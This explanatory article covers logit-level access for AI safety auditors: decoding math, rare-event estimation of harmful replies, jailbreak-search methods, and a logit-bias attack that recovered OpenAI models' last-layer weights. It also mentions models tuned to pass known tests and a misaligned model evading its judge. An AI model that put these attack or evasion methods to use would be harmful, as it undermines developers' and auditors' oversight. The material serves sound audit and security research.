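# Giving External Auditors Access to a Language Model's Token Probabilities Without Exposing Its Weights

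## What is logit-level access, and how does it differ from having the weights?

Logit-level access is permission to see the scores or probabilities that a language model computes for each possible next word, as well as the text it generates, without receiving a copy of the model. It matters mainly for safety audits of commercial AI systems.

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer, the company that owns it, trains it by adjusting billions of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model without asking the developer, so many developers keep them on their own servers and let outsiders only send prompts and read replies. An auditor, a person or body that tests the model independently of the developer, usually has the same limited access. Some safety questions are hard to answer this way. For example, an auditor who wants to know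 whether a model gives a particular harmful reply once in a hundred tries or once in a million can repeat the prompt and count. If the developer allows it, the auditor can instead calculate the rate from the probabilities the model computes when it generates text.

### From text to logits to tokens

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI has released to the public. At each step, the model uses its weights and the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Someone with full logit-level access to gpt-oss sees all 201,088 logits at each step, in addition to the one token that appears in the reply.

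Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. If uᵢ is the logit of token i and the vocabulary has n tokens, then

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(uₙ))

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words and the opening "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next position.

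Programmers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability. By the formula above, a token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. In the toy example, the logarithm of that sum is about 2.01, so "all" has a log-probability of about −0.81. Because the sum is the same for every token at a given step, a full list of log-probabilities preserves every difference between the logits and loses only a shared constant. This is why the term "logit-level access" can cover both logits and log-probabilities.

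### The probability of a whole response

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt and all the earlier tokens in place. Take a harmful reply three tokens long. Suppose the model gives the opening token a probability of 0.02, the next token 0.9 once the opening is there, and the last token 0.8 after those two. Then

0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0144

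or about one reply in 69. In natural logarithms the multiplication becomes an addition:

−3.912 + (−0.105) + (−0.223) = −4.240, and exp(−4.240) = 0.0144

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, gives the same method for finding a text's probability, which is to add up the tokens' log-probabilities and exponentiate the sum. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens. Logarithms keep the numbers manageable, because the product of many probabilities shrinks fast. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.000027, so a low probability for a long text doesn't mean the model is unlikely to write that kind of text.

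The auditor can submit the prompt with the reply already attached and read off the probability of each token in turn. This takes one pass through the model, whereas estimating the probability by counting how often the model gives that reply would take hundreds of samples or more. The method works only for one exact wording. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that there is no such shortcut for harmful content that can appear anywhere in a response. Very small probabilities can still matter in practice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, a service with a million daily queries would produce about one harmful output a day.

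In the example, nearly all of the improbability comes from the first token, which is realistic. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* that safety-trained models tend to place refusals on high-probability paths, so a search for harmful replies has to follow unlikely tokens, especially in the opening steps. The probabilities an auditor most wants may therefore belong to low-ranked tokens, and an interface that returns only top-k log-probabilities, those of the k most likely tokens, can omit them. The interface in OpenAI's 2023 guide returned at most five alternatives per position.

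### How decoding settings change the numbers

Decoding settings are the rules by which the program picks a token once it has the probabilities. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most likely one, so the same prompt gives the same reply every time. Under plain random sampling it draws each token in proportion to its probability. Commercial services mostly use something in between, and the commonest adjustment is temperature, a number τ by which the program divides every logit before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it, as Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example shows:

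| Next token | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Other settings remove the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, it keeps "all", "the" and "your", which together reach 0.92, and rescales their probabilities to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. The probability of "that" drops from 0.08 to zero.

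With the same weights and prompt, sampling settings can greatly change the probability of a whole response. The three-token reply above has a probability of 0.0144 at a temperature of 1. If we assume for simplicity that each step has only one alternative token, a temperature of 0.5 lowers this to about 0.0004, or one reply in 2,600. Greedy decoding lowers it to exactly zero because the reply's opening token is not the most likely one. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 does the same, because the alternative opening token has a probability of 0.98 and so fills the 0.95 cutoff by itself.

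A claim that a harmful reply is less likely than some limit therefore means little without the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues define the probability of a response for a given model, prompt and decoding strategy. In their tests, seemingly minor changes to the settings could dramatically alter a model's vulnerability, so a pass under one configuration is weak evidence about another.

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, returns raw log-probabilities by default, meaning those from before it applies temperature, repetition penalties and the top-k or top-p cut. Its previous version returned the adjusted values. An operator can switch between the two, so two auditors could receive different numbers for the same token without either noticing. Raw values for the full vocabulary are more useful because an auditor can use them to calculate the effect of any temperature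 or top-p setting. Adjusted values describe only one configuration and leave out the probabilities of the tokens it cut off.

### Levels of access

The usual terms for an auditor's level of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added two categories, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

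| Level | What the auditor gets | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs and sees outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, trial-and-error searches |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as sampling probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Runs any process on the model indirectly, with no way to copy its parameters | Gradient-based attacks, study of the model's internal workings, fine-tuning |
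| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | The ability to copy the parameters |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, results of internal tests | Review of the developer's data and methods |

In the table, activations are the intermediate values inside the model as it processes a text. Gradients show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. Outside-the-box access is independent of the other kinds, so an auditor can have the training documents without access to the model, or the reverse.

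Logit-level access is a form of grey-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists log-probabilities, logits and the freedom to change the sampling method as separate grey-box items. However, sources use the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box, Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies it as outside-the-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" to mean access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a company that deploys another firm's model. An agreement to give an auditor "grey-box access" therefore may not include logits unless it lists them.

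An auditor with logit access learns how the model scores possible next tokens after each text submitted, and the developer can count, limit or stop those submissions. An auditor with the weights could compute the same logits for any text, privately and without limit, and could also follow the activations, calculate gradients, retrain the model to remove its refusals, or pass the file to somebody else. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, only full white-box access allows copying. Their de facto white-box category shows that, at least in principle, an auditor can examine a model's internals without being able to take a copy. Still, Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, so sharing them carries some risk even if the weights stay private.

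### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that seeing only a model's replies is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible prompts to test, so the auditor has to guess which to try, and this has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). The choice of prompts also skews the result, and a developer who knows the test can change the model's behaviour on it without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. Most importantly, a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there are none. White-box methods are better at finding failures. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, began as white-box attacks on openly available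 models and then worked on the closed ones.

Casper and colleagues argue for white-box and outside-the-box access, and logits address only part of their argument. With logits, an auditor can largely determine how likely a model is to give a particular reply to a particular prompt. Logits help much less in choosing which prompts to try. Casper and colleagues regard many attacks that rely on sampling probabilities as a slow way of estimating gradients that a white-box auditor could compute directly.

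Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider black-box access the minimum an audit needs. They note that it exposes no proprietary code, costs less, and allows the same test to be used on different systems. They agree that it sometimes falls short and name log-probabilities as one useful supplement, but they consider access to the entire learning pipeline often unnecessary. They propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the parties first set the claim and the tolerable error rate, then work out what evidence the test requires. For an open-ended search for unknown dangers, Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access is stronger. An audit against a stated probability limit is narrower and suits Cen and Alur's approach well, because token probabilities can supply much of the evidence without anyone handing over the weights.

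### What each side needs to protect

The developer wants to protect the weights, which are expensive to produce and dangerous in the wrong hands. The auditor often needs to keep the test prompts secret too. If the developer sees them, they may end up in training data, or the developer may tune the model to pass, much as Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test. Prompts about weapons or cyberattacks can also be hazardous in themselves. To trust the result, the auditor has to know that the model under test is the one the public will use, and the developer has to know that the auditor has kept to the agreed bounds. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, defined as a case where each party requires something that the other wants to keep private. Ordinary practice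 protects only the developer, because the auditor sends prompts to the developer's servers and has to take the developer's word that nobody is recording them.

There are three kinds of methods for letting an auditor test a model using its token probabilities without being given its weights. A restricted API (application programming interface, which outside programs use to query a model) leaves the model on the developer's servers and returns a limited set of probabilities. A secure hardware enclave runs the model and the test together in encrypted memory that the machine's operator cannot read. Cryptographic computation lets the developer and auditor compute a result together, or lets the developer prove that it computed the result correctly, without revealing the secret inputs.

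## Which safety audits need token probabilities, and when is sampling enough?

The simplest way to find out how often a model gives a harmful reply is to send it the same prompt many times and count. This takes no special access. If each reply has a probability p of being harmful, the chance that n replies include at least one harmful one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful reply to a prompt, an auditor who draws 10,000 samples has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 samples, or about 3 million if the probability of a harmful reply is 1 in a million. The auditor has to repeat this sampling for every prompt, so the last column of the table multiplies the number of samples by 313, the number of prompts in StrongREJECT, a widely used set of harmful requests.

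| Probability of a harmful reply | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing one | The same for 313 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 94,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 940,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 9.4 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 940 million |

An auditor can use the same figures to decide when a model passes. If the true probability of a harmful reply were 1 in 10,000, a run of 30,000 harmless replies would happen only 5% of the time, so an auditor who sees one can say with 95% confidence that the probability is below that limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stricter textbook method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives both a lower and an upper limit. After n replies with none harmful, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n, and the lower limit is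 zero for any n.

Measuring a rate takes more samples than detecting a single case. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 suggest a rate of 1 in 1,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may need around a million samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that counting can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because the count will almost always be zero in both cases.

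Sampling is a very good method when auditors can collect enough replies. It counts harmful replies whatever their wording, and it tests the service as users meet it, with its filters and decoding settings in place. Taking more samples can also change how safe a model appears. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent the 313 StrongREJECT prompts to five openly available models with safety training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per prompt under greedy decoding, it answered 1.6% of the prompts harmfully. After 10,000 samples per prompt at a temperature of 1, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The ranking of models also changed, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers took few samples and less safe after 1,000. These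 measurements used only the text of the replies, about 3 million per model.

### One reply or all harmful replies

A limit on "the probability of a harmful output" can apply to one exact reply or to the total probability of all replies that a judge, usually another language model, would call harmful. If a model has a million possible harmful replies, each with a probability of one in a billion, every reply would pass a limit of one in a million, even though the total is one in 1,000. Auditors can estimate the total by sampling and calculate the probability of a single reply from its token probabilities.

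Audits of memorised text deal with exact wordings, so token probabilities suit them well. The standard test splits a passage in two, gives the model the first part and checks whether it reproduces the second exactly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) instead multiplies the token probabilities of the second part to find how likely the model is to reproduce it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a version that counts a passage as extractable if the model would reproduce it with at least a chosen probability. In one example the model would reproduce the passage with probability 0.14, but greedy decoding produces a different text and so would suggest that the passage is safe. The calculation needs no judge and has no sampling error. Measuring a probability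 of one in a billion takes no more computation than measuring one in ten, whereas an auditor who sees only text would need billions of samples to measure the smaller one. The same should hold for any harm that consists of a fixed string, such as a password or a private phone number.

Most harmful replies can be worded in many ways. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues, gives the example of a one-sentence instruction for making a toxic gas, which is equally useful with its clauses in a different order. A test for one wording misses the others, so the auditor has to search for harmful replies or find a way to add up their probabilities.

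### The jailbreak oracle

Lin and colleagues turn the search into a yes-or-no question, which they call the jailbreak oracle problem. For a given model, prompt, decoding strategy and judge, does any single harmful reply have a probability at or above a threshold?

A fixed threshold would not work, because a limit that made sense for ten tokens would rule out practically every reply of 200. Lin and colleagues therefore compare each harmful reply with ordinary replies of the same length. They define the n-token response likelihood, Lₙ, as the expected probability of the first n tokens of a reply that the model generates under the chosen decoding strategy. The threshold for a reply of n tokens is then

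τ(n) = ε · Lₙ

where the auditor chooses ε. The answer is "Sat" (short for satisfiable) if the search finds a harmful reply with a probability of at least τ(n), and the reply itself serves as proof. The answer is "Unsat" if the search finishes without finding one. If time runs out first, the result is a "Timeout", which leaves the question open.

Lin and colleagues define ε as a ratio, but they describe their default value, 10⁻⁴, as if it were a rate, corresponding to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. At that value, a Sat answer means that some harmful reply is at least a ten-thousandth as likely as a typical reply of its length. For example, if every token had a probability of 0.9, L₁₀₀ would be 0.000027, and the threshold for a 100-token reply would be about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 370 million. How often users would see harmful text also depends on how many similar replies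 there are, which the oracle does not count. In the experiments, the baseline Lₙ came from replies to harmless prompts, so "typical" means typical of ordinary conversation.

Lin and colleagues tested their program, BOA, on eight openly available models with 128 harmful prompts and ten minutes of computing per prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found a harmful reply above the threshold for 24.2% of the prompts, while plain sampling found one for 11.7% after processing the same number of tokens. The gain was small for models that readily give harmful replies. On Vicuna 1.5, sampling succeeded on 91.4% of prompts and BOA on 95.3%. At ε = 1, which requires a reply to be at least as likely as a typical reply of the same length, BOA found a harmful reply for 12.5% of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the share rose to 31.3%.

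The results are much weaker evidence of safety. The search timed out on 41% of prompts for Llama 3.1 70B and 70% for Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 128 prompts for the 8B model, 89 timed out and 31 returned Sat, so the search finished and found nothing on only 8. Lin and colleagues call BOA a falsification tool rather than a formal verifier. It can show that a model breaks a limit, but failing to find a harmful reply does not certify that the model keeps to it.

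This kind of audit cannot run on text alone. The program needs the probability of each possible next token to follow unlikely branches, and it multiplies the probabilities of a reply's tokens to compare the reply with the threshold. BOA considers up to 512 candidate tokens at each step.

### Bounding the total

Nazeri and colleagues add up the probabilities of different harmful replies to get a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful reply. They assume that a reply stays harmful once it becomes harmful, so they can count the probability of a harmful opening once instead of adding up all its possible endings. This bound always holds if the judge correctly identifies harmful replies, whereas a confidence interval can miss the true value.

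Nazeri and colleagues compared the two approaches on a budget of only 1,000 generated tokens. When they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank, their method found harmful replies with a total probability of up to 1.3 in a million, depending on the decoding settings. Sampling found none, which gave a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of around 10%. The true probability could therefore have been anywhere from about one in a million to one in ten, a range that includes most thresholds an auditor might set. On a different prompt, Phi-4 yielded a lower bound of at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is correct but of no practical use. A bigger token budget would narrow the range, but a lower bound can only show that a model fails an audit, and the upper bound still comes from sampling. The published search also uses the model's internal activations to decide where to look, although someone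 with only log-probabilities could check the resulting sum.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes a program that bounds the probability that a reply obeys a given rule, without relying on statistical confidence. The lower bound starts at 0 and the upper bound at 1. In the version that uses sampling, each new reply that obeys the rule adds its probability to the lower bound, and each one that breaks it subtracts its probability from the upper bound. The program can stop as soon as both bounds are on the same side of the limit. This could in principle certify a model, but to show that rule-breaking replies have a total probability below one in a million, the program would have to account for all but a millionth of the model's output probability. That is realistic for short or tightly constrained answers but much harder for free text. If every reply had a probability of 0.000027, as in the example above,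 the program would need to examine over 37,000 of them for a single prompt, and most long replies are far less likely than that.

### Estimating the total with fewer samples

An auditor who can accept an estimate in place of a strict bound has more options. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They create an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, sample from that version, and then correct for the alteration. With k samples x₁, …, xₖ from the altered model, the estimate is

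(1/k) × [h(x₁)·p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ)·p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)]

Here p is the probability of the reply under the original model, q is its probability under the altered one, and h is 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 if not. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model than under the original therefore counts as 1/1,000. The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every reply the original can.

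With this method, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to get matching results. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Log-probability access would supply p, but making the altered model requires access to the original's internals, a limitation the researchers list. They leave to future work a version that needs only logits and the ability to write the beginning of the model's reply.

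The largest efficiency gains so far also require the weights. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create the altered model by changing the original's weights. They tested more than 300 kinds of event, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the tests they could check best, on whether certain tokens appear in the output, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even counting the computation needed to make the altered model. The individual estimates were still rough: on GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. The study used two models far smaller than leading commercial ones, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights, because checking such estimates takes an enormous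 number of samples.

Liu and colleagues use a different method that doesn't require an altered model. Their program generates many replies in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy some of the unfinished replies that seem likely to become harmful and drop some of the others. It adjusts how much each one counts so that the final estimate stays correct on average. To sort the unfinished replies, it can use either the model's internal activations or the judge's score for the text so far. With the judge's score, the auditor only needs a way to make the model continue a partial reply, without access to weights or logits.

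On three types of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the text-only version's average estimates were off by 32% to 61%, compared with 14% to 26% for the version with internal activations. Brute-force sampling put the rate of harmful replies to these requests between 0.25% and 3.8%. The researchers also tested a much rarer event, with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, on a small story-writing model. Compared with plain sampling, the text-only version was less than half as efficient, and the best version with activations was about twice as efficient.

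Sampling text is enough when an audit covers a few hundred prompts and the limit on the total probability of harm is about 1 in 10,000 or higher. It can also show that a model fails a stricter limit if harmful replies turn up often. Auditors need token probabilities when the limit applies to an exact wording or to any single reply. When the limit on the total is very low, token probabilities help show that a model fails, but the efficient estimates published so far also use weights or activations.

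### From the tested prompts to all the others

The methods above estimate the risk for a prompt the auditor has already chosen, but a small change to that prompt can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the StrongREJECT prompts in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. An audit that tested only the original wording would have passed the model under almost any limit.

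Jones and colleagues try to predict the risk from prompts that nobody has tested yet. They call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If users send n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk usually comes from the few most dangerous prompts, and a larger set of prompts will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities, after a simple transformation, grow roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest values in a test set and extend it to the number of prompts in the deployment.

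They tested this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which is more dangerous than being too high. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, which won't be true if attackers adapt to the model or people start using it for something new.

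Log-probabilities made most of these experiments practical. The researchers computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass per prompt, instead of sampling replies to each of the many thousands of prompts. They also used the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. Both are stand-ins for the probability of any useful harmful answer. To check them, the researchers ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, with at least 100 sampled replies for each of 10,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probabilities often followed the same pattern, and the forecasts remained accurate. An auditor with text alone could make the same kind of forecast, but would need at least 100 times as many queries. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the stand-ins with their own estimates, but that would again require the weights.

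Wu and Hilton study a simpler case in which the model always picks its most likely token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. They estimate how often a random prompt makes the model pick a particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and established the true values by running about 4 billion random prompts through very small models. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few to estimate such low probabilities by counting. Logits help because they show how close the model came to picking the token. Even if the token never ranks first, an auditor can measure the gap between its logit and the highest one on each prompt, then extrapolate from the pattern of gaps to estimate how often it would rank first. Wu and Hilton included a basic version of this method as a baseline. Their most accurate methods search for prompts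 that produce the token, which requires gradients that logit-level access does not provide. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, continue this work with a method that samples the model's internal activations.

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) defines a certificate that caps the probability of a given unwanted reply for every prompt, including deliberate attacks. In practice the certificate covers a finite list of unwanted replies, so it has the same weakness as other tests of exact wordings. For example, the paper recommends a limit of about one in a billion for a system that handles 10 requests a second, or about 315 million a year. If every request carried the maximum permitted risk, an unwanted reply would appear about once in three years.

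### What a threshold audit can miss

At limits this low, the judge's mistakes can matter more than the number of samples. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a safe model will seem to have a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. People can recheck the flagged replies, but they are unlikely to find the harmful ones the judge missed among millions of others. The choice of judge can also change the result. In a development test on Llama 2, Lin and colleagues found jailbreaks for 35% of prompts with a simple word filter as the judge and for 70% with the best language model they tried. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful output that its judge fails to recognise.

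A pass also applies only to the decoding settings tested. Lin and colleagues found 30 prompts out of 128 for which Llama 3.1 8B seemed safe under its default settings but gave a harmful reply under every alternative they tried. With top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of candidate tokens even when the model strongly favours a refusal, they found harmful replies for more than 90% of the prompts. If customers can change the settings, an audit has to cover the whole permitted range.

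Both studies tested single replies, but many real attacks develop over several turns of conversation. For those, an auditor would have to model what the user says next, and the result would depend on that model too. Systems that write out their reasoning before they answer raise a similar problem. The probability of an answer depends on the reasoning before it, so one pass gives the probability after only one line of reasoning. To get the overall probability, the auditor has to go back to sampling and average over many possible lines of reasoning. Angell and colleagues show how to extend their formula to this case by treating the reasoning and the answer as one long text, but they have not tested it. The calculation requires probabilities for the reasoning tokens as well as the answer, so an interface that hides the reasoning would not provide enough data.

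## What can token probabilities reveal about a proprietary model?

Full lists of token probabilities reveal some information about a model's weights, because the shape of the last layer leaves a regular pattern in the logits. In 2024 researchers used this pattern to recover nearly all the information in the last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20, but they could not recover earlier layers of either model. Token probabilities can also reveal a hidden prompt, details of a user's image or passages from the training data.

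### Why logits carry a trace of the weights

Before a language model scores the possible next tokens, its earlier layers condense the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, x. The length of this list, h, is the model's hidden dimension. The last layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the hidden vector. A single multiplication gives the logits:

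u = W · x

A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its hidden dimension. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) lists a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for LLaMA 65B, Meta's 2023 model. The model therefore computes 32,000 logits at each step from a hidden state of only 8,192 numbers.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, so W, the matrix that converts the hidden vector into logits, has four rows and two columns. The four logits at each step are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. Because only two numbers can vary, all these points lie on one plane. Any two outputs determine the plane, unless one is a multiple of the other, and every later output is a weighted sum of those two. The prompt determines where on the plane a point falls, but the plane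 itself depends only on W.

In a real model, the plane becomes a flat space with h dimensions, called a subspace. Anyone with enough full lists of logits can work out the number of dimensions they occupy, which is the hidden dimension. They can also work out where the subspace lies, which gives most of the information in W. Log-probabilities have the same weakness, because each list differs from the logits only by a constant, and subtracting the list's average removes it.

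The subspace does not determine W completely. If G is any invertible table with h rows and h columns, then

(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · x) = W · x

so two models with different last layers and different hidden vectors can produce identical logits. An outsider who knows the subspace still doesn't know which system of coordinates the model uses inside it. Carlini and colleagues prove that, for a standard language model, nobody can recover W exactly from the logits alone.

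### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues first checked their method on six openly available models. They measured the hidden dimension correctly to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then tested five of its commercial models.

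| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five hidden dimensions. For ada and babbage, the researchers recovered the whole last layer, apart from the unknown table G. After they corrected for G, the typical error was below 0.0007, so the recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones. To protect the weights, they chose not to recover the last layer of the other three models. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the hidden dimension of the GPT-3.5 models, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

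Carlini and colleagues could not recover the layers before the last one. Those layers contain nonlinear operations, so their weights don't leave the same simple pattern in the output, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack. The last layer is a small part of a large model and can't generate text alone. In LLaMA 65B it would hold 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it, although the hidden dimension is a clue to the model's overall size and the layer might help with other attacks.

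None of these services returned full lists of logits, but the researchers could reconstruct them because the services returned a few log-probabilities and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias. In a blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they say they warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combined logit bias with log-probabilities, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

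An auditor with full logit-level access would receive complete lists of logits and would not need to reconstruct them. The number of lists needed to recover the last layer is only slightly larger than the hidden dimension, and every token position in a reply provides one. A single 100-token reply to each of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts would give 31,300 lists, almost four times the hidden dimension of LLaMA 65B. A developer that provides full logits for an ordinary audit should therefore assume that it has also disclosed the last layer, up to the unknown table G.

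### Using the leak to detect a changed model

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same leak and published it in the same month, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. They measured between 4,600 and 4,650 but guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the measurement up. Models with that hidden dimension typically have around 7 billion weights, but gpt-3.5-turbo could have many more if it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

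Carlini and colleagues treat the leak as a vulnerability. Finlayson and colleagues think developers could reasonably leave it open, because it lets customers and auditors check which model a service is running. Each model has its own subspace, and even a little more training moves it. When they took an output from one saved version of Pythia-70M, a small open model, it fitted the subspace of that version and not those of the versions saved just before and after. An outsider who compares outputs over time could draw the following conclusions:

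| Change in the logits for a fixed prompt | Change in the subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No update |
| Yes | None | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| Yes | Small and regular | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that makes a limited change to the weights |
| Yes | Complete | Full fine-tuning |

Finlayson and colleagues had not yet found an efficient way to detect the LoRA case. The method could still help auditors confirm that the model they tested is the one the public uses. A changed subspace is good evidence that the last layer has changed, but a matching subspace is weaker evidence that the models are the same, because a developer could retrain the earlier layers and leave the last one as it was. Auditors would also need probabilities from the public service, which many developers don't provide.

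A dishonest provider could also fake this kind of signature, since anyone who has worked out the subspace can make new outputs that lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature that is harder to fake. Nearly all current language models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length before the last layer, which puts the possible vectors on the surface of a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates this sphere, so the logits lie on the surface of an ellipsoid within the subspace. If a developer gave the ellipsoid's parameters to a trusted third party, that party could check whether a disputed output came from the model.

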